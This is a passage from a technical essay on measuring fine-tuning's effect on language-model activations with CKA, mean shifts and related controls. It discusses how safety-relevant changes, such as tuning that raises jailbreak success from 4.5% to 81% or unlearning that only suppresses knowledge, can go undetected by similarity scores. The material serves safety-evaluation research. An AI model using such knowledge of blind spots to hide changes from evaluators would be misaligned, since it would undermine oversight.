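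The other two models, WildGuard and LlamaGuard, both have a CKA of 0.83, yet WildGuard's refusals fell from seven prompts in 20 to one, while LlamaGuard's rose from one to three. LlamaGuard's rise could easily be chance, and keyword counts are a poor test of that model, since 90% of its answers counted as neither refusal nor compliance even before tuning. The evidence for WildGuard's decline is stronger, because the share of successful attacks across four sets of attack prompts rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

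Its Fisher score rose slightly at the same time. The distance between the means fell by 28%, which Hossain and colleagues take as a sign that the boundary had eroded. However, the Fisher score implies that the spread within the groups also fell, by about 31%. Most of the change could therefore be a uniform contraction of the activations, which would leave the two groups as easy to separate as before. CKA ignores uniform contraction, so something else must have lowered it to 0.83.

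Repeated prompts make the scores harder to trust. The full set has 40 harmful entries, of which 38 are distinct, and 40 harmless entries, of which only 20 are distinct. The CKA calculation uses 64 of these 80 entries. Two copies of a prompt have identical activations in each model, so they produce a large matching entry off the diagonal of both Gram matrices. This can raise the score of otherwise unrelated activations, and debiasing does not remove the effect. But because the set mixes harmful and harmless prompts, centring preserves the gap between the two groups, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' work, which scores each group separately.

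Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety more reliably than how far the activations moved. In Granite Guardian, their defence restored CKA to 0.98 and refusals to 75%, although the activations still moved a long way. But the defence penalises changes on the same kind of safety prompts that they use to measure the geometry, so they partly trained for a high score. In LlamaGuard, the defence left CKA at 0.83 while refusals rose from 15% to 25%. The evidence that CKA predicts safety is weak, because it comes from three models, one of which had broken down.

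### High scores alongside large changes in behaviour

In *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, mean CKA stayed above 0.988 even though ordinary fine-tuning on finance data raised the share of successful attacks from 4.5% to 81%. The paper concludes that the failure lies in the model's output and not in its representations, but the score can't support that conclusion because CKA can stay high when representations shift substantially. In the earlier example with 100 directions, shifting half the prompts by two standard deviations gave a CKA of 0.985, and applying the same shift to every prompt would have given 1. Averaging over layers can also hide a large drop in a few of them.

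The same contrast appears in *PRISM* by Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), which is about reasoning rather than safety. They trained models first on about 27 billion tokens of maths, code, science and general text (mid-training), and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They ran 200 encyclopaedia articles, 200 web pages and 200 maths problems through three models with about 8 billion parameters, and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each input.

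Measured by CKA, the models' representations were almost the same before and after reinforcement learning. The lowest score in any layer was between 0.9993 and 0.9999, depending on the model and the inputs. Yet the share of held-out maths problems solved rose from 43% to 65% for Llama-3.1 and from 62% to 83% for Nemotron-H. Mid-training changed the representations much more, with CKA as low as 0.41 in one layer of Nemotron-H.

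The paper prints the short formula for CKA, which gives uncentred alignment if applied to raw activations. In that case, large mean activation vectors could have produced the scores near 1, especially after averaging over tokens. The score of 0.41 after mid-training shows that this didn't happen at every layer, but it could still have happened at others.

Runwal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works within the geometry that mid-training created. Reinforcement learning changed the weights 370 to 580 times less than mid-training did, which supports this conclusion. But small changes can accumulate as a model writes a solution more than a thousand tokens long, and the CKA scores were computed on fixed text, not on the solutions. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models safer, and a CKA of 0.999 after such training would be no reason to think that the model's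 behaviour was unchanged.

Putting these results side by side shows how loosely CKA tracks behaviour:

| Change to the model | CKA | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned on reasoning | 0.459 (last layer, harmful prompts) | Harmful answers: 10% → 20% |
| WildGuard, tuned on ordinary instructions | 0.83 (last layer, mixed prompts) | Successful attacks: 9% → 17% |
| Safety-trained model, tuned on finance | above 0.988 (mean) | Successful attacks: 4.5% → 81% |
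| Llama-3.1, reinforcement learning | 0.9996 (lowest layer, maths problems) | Problems solved: 43% → 65% |

The models, prompts and layers differ between rows, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the lowest score came with one of the smaller changes in behaviour, and the two highest scores came with the largest changes.

### Reporting the shift separately

One remedy is to measure the mean shift alongside CKA. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* to test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Their formula for CKA explicitly applies the centring matrix H to both Gram matrices, so it ignores the mean shift. To measure that shift separately, they find the two directions in which the original activations vary most, calculate how far the mean activation moves in that plane, and average this distance over the layers.

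The main experiments trained the language model Yi-6B to predict chosen documents badly, a common method of unlearning. After a single unlearning request, accuracy on those documents fell from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate, while CKA on the same documents stayed close to 1. A short round of fine-tuning on the documents restored most of the lost accuracy. The knowledge had survived, so in this case the high CKA was a better guide to what the model retained than the drop in accuracy.

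They next made 100 requests in a row and again tried to restore the knowledge:

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Shift after unlearning | Shift after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy collapsed at all three learning rates, but only the collapse at the highest rate was permanent. The size of the shift distinguished that case before retraining began. CKA led to the same conclusion, since it remained high or recovered at the two lower rates and stayed low at the highest. Both measures can therefore detect severe damage, but the experiment doesn't include a case where the activations shifted and CKA failed to detect it, which is the situation that matters most for refusal.

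The shift measure could also miss such a case, because it covers only the two directions of greatest variation. If training moves the activations along a direction in which they previously varied little, the mean hardly moves in those two directions. On harmful prompts alone, CKA would be 1 and the reported shift would be close to zero. Taking the difference between the full mean vectors avoids this problem, as does projecting onto a direction chosen for its relation to refusal.

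The distances also have no common scale, so a shift of a given size can mean very different things in two models. After unlearning at the lowest rate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the chosen documents was 0.1% with a shift of 1.8, while Qwen3-14B's was still 75.2% with a shift of 25.9. Both models recovered after retraining.

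## How should centred measures be used and reported?

Which differences a measure may ignore depends on whether the two sets of activations share coordinates, so that is the first thing to settle. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so comparing them requires CKA's invariances, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) explains for language models trained from different random seeds.

A model usually keeps its coordinates during fine-tuning. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) tracked an image model during fine-tuning on eight tasks and found that most layers' activations kept similar directions and lengths. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that the activation patterns of individual neurons changed little in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5. A researcher can check this by correlating each unit's activations before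 and after fine-tuning. The check would fail if someone had also pruned units or, as QuaRot does, rotated the activations.

If the coordinates match, subtracting one activation matrix from the other keeps differences that CKA discards. For example, if tuning rotated a layer's activations and left the later weights unchanged, the model's output would change but CKA would stay at 1.

### Splitting the change into two parts

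Let x be the activation on a prompt before tuning and y the activation on the same prompt afterwards. Their means over the prompts are μ and ν, and x̃ and ỹ are the centred activations. Then

y − x = (ν − μ) + (ỹ − x̃).

Squaring this and averaging over prompts gives a cross term, which is zero because the centred activations average to zero. What remains is exact for any set of prompts:

E|y − x|² = |ν − μ|² + E|ỹ − x̃|².

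CKA ignores the squared mean shift, and it captures only part of the centred change because it also ignores rotation and overall scale. Both quantities therefore belong in a report alongside CKA. Activations often grow with depth, so dividing both quantities by the original variance, E|x̃|², makes layers comparable.

With n prompts, the estimate of the squared mean shift is too high by about 1/(n − 1) of the centred change, because random changes rarely average to exactly zero. The excess is about 5% of the centred change for 20 prompts and 0.5% for 200, and it is easy to subtract.

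For a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the split can go further. As before, let s be the average change on harmless prompts, g the additional average change on harmful ones and eᵢ the change specific to prompt i. If a share p of the prompts is harmful,

E|y − x|² = |s + pg|² + p(1 − p)|g|² + E|e|².

CKA on the mixture can reflect g only through the middle term. Scoring the two groups separately gives g directly, because g is the mean shift on harmful prompts minus the mean shift on harmless ones.

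*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applied the two-part split to 18 language models, each tuned on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. At the last token of the input, the mean shift accounted for 83% of the squared change after LoRA and 81% after full fine-tuning. CKA on these inputs could therefore reflect at most about a fifth of the change. The mean shift's share might be lower on more varied prompts, because the inputs for one task have a similar format and purpose.

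Even if a large share of the change is common to all inputs, that doesn't show that the model learned a shift. The researchers also tried LoRAs with random weights. The changes these LoRAs made on individual inputs had an average cosine of 0.84 with their own mean, compared with 0.91 for trained LoRAs. This is expected if activations have a long mean, because multiplying them all by the same matrix sends most of them in a similar direction. If their spread is 0.66 times the length of the mean, as in the last layer of Gemma-2 2B, about 70% of a random matrix's squared output is in the shared part.

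The direction of the shift is more informative. One constant vector per layer, trained separately, reached about the same average accuracy as LoRA (74.6% and 74.5%, up from 62.0%). These vectors had an average cosine of 0.64 with the mean shift from trained LoRAs, but only 0.06 with the mean shift from random LoRAs.

The size of each part also doesn't show how much behaviour depends on it. Keeping only the shared part of what LoRA adds preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy. Removing the shared part still preserved 61%, and two other ways of removing it preserved 84% and 75%, so either part could produce most of the gain. In updates trained without LoRA's low-rank restriction, the shared part made up 95% of what the update added, compared with 90% for LoRA. Yet on traits such as answering in a given language or persona, the shared part alone preserved only 69% of the gain, compared with 87%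 for LoRA.

### Which mean to subtract

When comparing two unrelated models, researchers should subtract each model's own mean, because the models' origins have no common meaning. When comparing a model before and after tuning, they should subtract each version's own mean if the question is whether the arrangement of the prompts' representations changed.

If the score should also reflect the shift, researchers can instead use a fixed reference mean, which is the base model's mean activation on harmless prompts at the same layer and token position and with the same chat template. They subtract this one vector from both versions' activations on every prompt and compute uncentred alignment. A standard CKA function would centre the activations again and remove the shift.

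This works because it removes the long mean that both versions share. In the earlier example with 100 directions and a shared mean of length 10, uncentred alignment on the harmful prompts was 0.9986 after training shifted them all. If harmless prompts have the same mean in the base model, subtracting it lowers the alignment to 0.51.

But if the base model already places harmful prompts at a distance of 10 from harmless ones, in a direction perpendicular to the new shift, subtracting the harmless mean leaves a vector of length 10 in both versions and the score returns to 0.9986. The score also doesn't show the direction of the shift, so it can supplement the mean shifts but not replace them.

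### Prompts and tokens

Researchers should compute similarity scores separately for harmful prompts, harmless prompts and a mixture of the two, since each can miss a change that another reveals. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined models fine-tuned to play a word-guessing game. The models' activations shifted roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts, so a test on neutral prompts alone would have greatly understated the change.

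The harmful and harmless prompts should match in length, style and variety, because CKA depends on how varied a set of prompts is. The harmful prompts should cover several categories of harm, and every prompt in both sets should be distinct. Some harmless prompts should mention dangerous subjects, so that a difference between the sets doesn't just reflect their topics.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) measures changes in two ways because the choice of token involves a trade-off. Averaging over the prompt can capture information spread across it but may dilute the signal, while the last token often holds what matters most for the next word. The last token is a reasonable default. In a test by Gröger and colleagues, a LoRA kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model read the input, and 12% when it was active only while the model wrote its answer. For models that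 reason at length before answering, activations during the reasoning are also worth measuring. Both versions of the model must then process the same text so that the rows correspond.

Anyone who averages activations over tokens should check how much the first token contributes to the average. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave almost any two words a cosine similarity of about 1, because the activation at one early position dominated the average. Excluding the first token fixed this.

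A researcher interested in early tokens can compute a separate mean shift at each position, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did. It also helps to estimate how far each shift would move the activations at the end of the network, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) did, because a long shift may have less effect there than a short one.

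### Sample size and controls

The number of prompts should be well above the activations' effective dimension, and the estimator should be debiased CKA. For one pair of layers chosen in advance, its baseline is simple. Shi and colleagues prove that if one shuffles the inputs of one model, debiased CKA averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√(2 / (n(n − 3))),

whatever the models are. This is 0.029 for 50 inputs and 0.007 for 200. Choosing the best of many layers requires the calibration described earlier.

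Shuffling tests whether two models are related at all, which is useful for separately trained models. But a lightly tuned model will nearly always resemble its predecessor more than chance would explain, so another tuned model is a more useful baseline. One control repeats the safety training with a different random seed to show how much the measures vary between runs. A second tunes the same base model on harmless data, with the same method, number of steps and chat template, to show how much of the change any tuning would cause. To test whether g could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the prompts and recompute g.

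The usual bootstrap for confidence intervals draws prompts with replacement, so some appear more than once, and these duplicates can inflate even debiased CKA. Repeatedly drawing half of the prompts without replacement avoids this, but the resulting spread must be rescaled to the full sample size.

The table matches common questions to measures:

| Question | Mean to subtract | Measure | Baseline or control |
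|---|---|---|---|
| Do two unrelated models arrange inputs alike? | Each model's own | Debiased CKA and neighbour overlap | Shuffled inputs |
| How much did tuning change a layer? | None | Squared mean shift and centred change | Same training, new seed |
| Did tuning move harmful prompts relative to harmless ones? | None | Difference between the two mean shifts (g) | Benign tuning, shuffled labels |
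| Did the arrangement within a group change? | Each version's own, per group | Debiased CKA and centred change, per group | Benign tuning |
| Does the change affect behaviour? | None | Effect of removing or adding the change | Random change of equal size |

### An example report

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, and a researcher compares its activations with those of its predecessor at layer 16, on the last token of the prompt. The prompts are 400 harmful requests in ten categories and 400 harmless ones of similar length and topic, with no duplicates. Both versions use the same chat template. The control is the same base model tuned for the same number of steps on harmless data. The researcher scales the activations so that the base model's variance within each group is 100. The effective dimension is also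 100.

| Measure | Safety training | Benign control |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA, all prompts | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Debiased CKA, harmful prompts | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Debiased CKA, harmless prompts | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Squared mean shift, harmful prompts | 40.0 | 25.1 |
| Squared mean shift, harmless prompts | 36.0 | 25.0 |
| Centred change, either group | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Additional shift on harmful prompts (length of g) | 2.0 | 0.3 |
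| Distance between group means | 2.0 → 4.0 | 2.0 → 2.3 |
| Alignment after subtracting the reference mean, harmful prompts | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Harmful requests refused | 61% → 94% | 61% → 60% |

CKA on the harmful prompts is almost the same for both models, so it misses a difference between safety training and benign tuning that the mean shifts show. Most of the shift from safety training also occurs on harmless prompts, and the control has a similar shift, so much of it probably comes from tuning in general. The models differ most clearly in the additional shift on harmful prompts, which is nearly seven times as long after safety training as in the control. This larger shift coincides with the rise in refusals, but that doesn't prove it caused the rise. To test that, the researcher would have to remove g from the tuned model's activations and see whether refusals fell.

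### Cut-offs

Researchers sometimes turn CKA into a yes-or-no result by choosing a cut-off. *The System Prompt Illusion* counts a layer as changed if a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's query) brings its average CKA with the no-prompt baseline below 0.95. The share of changed layers ranged from 3.6% in the least affected of 17 models to 68.8% in the most affected. With a cut-off of 0.90, the range was 0% to 54.5%, and with 0.99 it was 10.3% to 81.8%. The models ranked in nearly the same order at each cut-off, so the study supports claims about which models changed more. It doesn't support a claim that a particular share of layers changed, because that share depends on the cut-off.

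The study justifies its 0.95 cut-off by comparing activations under identical prompts, which gave an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. It reports that the cut-off is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but these figures give about 16. That is still far enough outside the noise to show that a score below 0.95 reflects a real change, but it doesn't show that a change scoring above 0.95 is too small to matter.

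A simple model shows how large a change a CKA cut-off can allow. Suppose tuning adds variation that is unrelated to the original activations but spread over the same directions in the same proportions. If its typical size is ε times the original spread, CKA is 1/(1 + ε²). CKA changes slowly near 1 because ε is squared. A cut-off of 0.99 allows changes of up to 10% of the original spread, 0.95 allows 23%, and 0.90 allows 33%. The study proves a more general version of this result.

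The choice matters most for the study's conclusion that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. Safety prompts changed 7.3% of layers, only slightly more than minimal prompts such as "You are an AI" (4.9%), whereas prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3%. Yet linear classifiers identified which of five types of system prompt a model had received, with an average accuracy of 97.8% and at least 85% at every layer.

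Centring could also explain this result. If a safety prompt adds the same vector to every token of a query (the rows in this comparison), centring removes that vector and CKA remains 1. The classifiers used the uncentred differences, which include it. Reporting the mean shift for each type of prompt would show whether safety prompts really changed the activations less. Publishing the CKA of every layer would let readers apply their own cut-off. Alternatively, the cut-off could be based on a control.

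### Similarity and function

No measure of similarity is best for every purpose. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 measures on six tests, such as whether a measure separates models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The language models were BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, all small by current standards, and none of the tests concerned refusal.

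Even a measure that ranks first can fail individual tests. For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, CKA correlated fairly well with differences in the models' output probabilities (0.48) but not with differences in their accuracy (−0.06). Rescaling the activations also affected the results. Two of the measures rotate one set of activations onto the other and record the remaining distance, and they differ only in whether they first rescale both sets to the same size. In one graph network, the correlation with differences in output was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it. Both measures subtract the mean, so the benchmark doesn't show what centring contributes.

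Models can also have similar representations without solving problems in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested 14 models on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA between models was higher on problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). Overlap among nearest neighbours showed the same pattern. Maths was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The study reports that the results held with and without centring.

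CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). I would put less weight on this comparison because the study used ordinary CKA, which rises as the number of inputs falls, and the number of problems in each group varied between pairs of models. This small-sample bias may also partly explain why untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

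The study trained a linear classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly. The classifier also predicted whether another model would answer correctly, with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so the shared information was weak. To test whether the models used this information, the study removed the corresponding directions from their activations, which changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

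The layers whose representations change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. CKA between the original and tuned models fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They measured each connection's importance to a task by estimating how much the output would change if that connection carried activations from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. The most important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most.

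The estimates were checked by replacing the activations on the 400 highest-ranked connections. This reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The mismatch between change and importance probably arises because changes accumulate. A small adjustment in an early layer alters the input to every later one, so the last layers can change a great deal even if their own weights contribute little to the task. None of the tasks involved safety, but the same accumulation could mislead anyone who looks for the effects of safety training in the layers where CKA fell most.

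The system-prompt study, by contrast, provides some evidence that low CKA can help locate layers that affect behaviour. In 16 of 17 models, restoring the original activations in the five layers with the lowest CKA changed the output on coding queries more than restoring them in the five layers with the highest. However, restoring a layer that changed a lot is a larger intervention, and the comparison didn't adjust for its size.

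Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether one model could use another's activations. A small network trained to translate activations between models identified the matching activation among 20 questions 45% to 50% of the time for three model pairs, against 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activations into the second model while it generated text. Only the pair with Qwen2-0.5B as the source and Phi-3-mini as the target showed an effect. Its output matched the source question in 23.3% of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted activation came from a different question. The two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target showed no effect, although one of them had the highest accuracy in the matching test. This is modest evidence because the trials were few and the models small, but it shows that a good match between activations doesn't guarantee that they will work in another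 model.

Low similarity doesn't prove a functional difference either, as Davari and colleagues showed with the networks they retrained. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for networks trained to have low CKA with one another, and recommends measuring functional differences from the networks' outputs.

CKA can still help predict behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) used four versions of CKA and found consistent trends between how similar two models were and how they behaved when interacting. This relationship can help researchers choose which pairs of models to test, if it holds for models outside the original sample. To learn whether a particular change in activations matters, a researcher has to intervene on it and measure what the model does.
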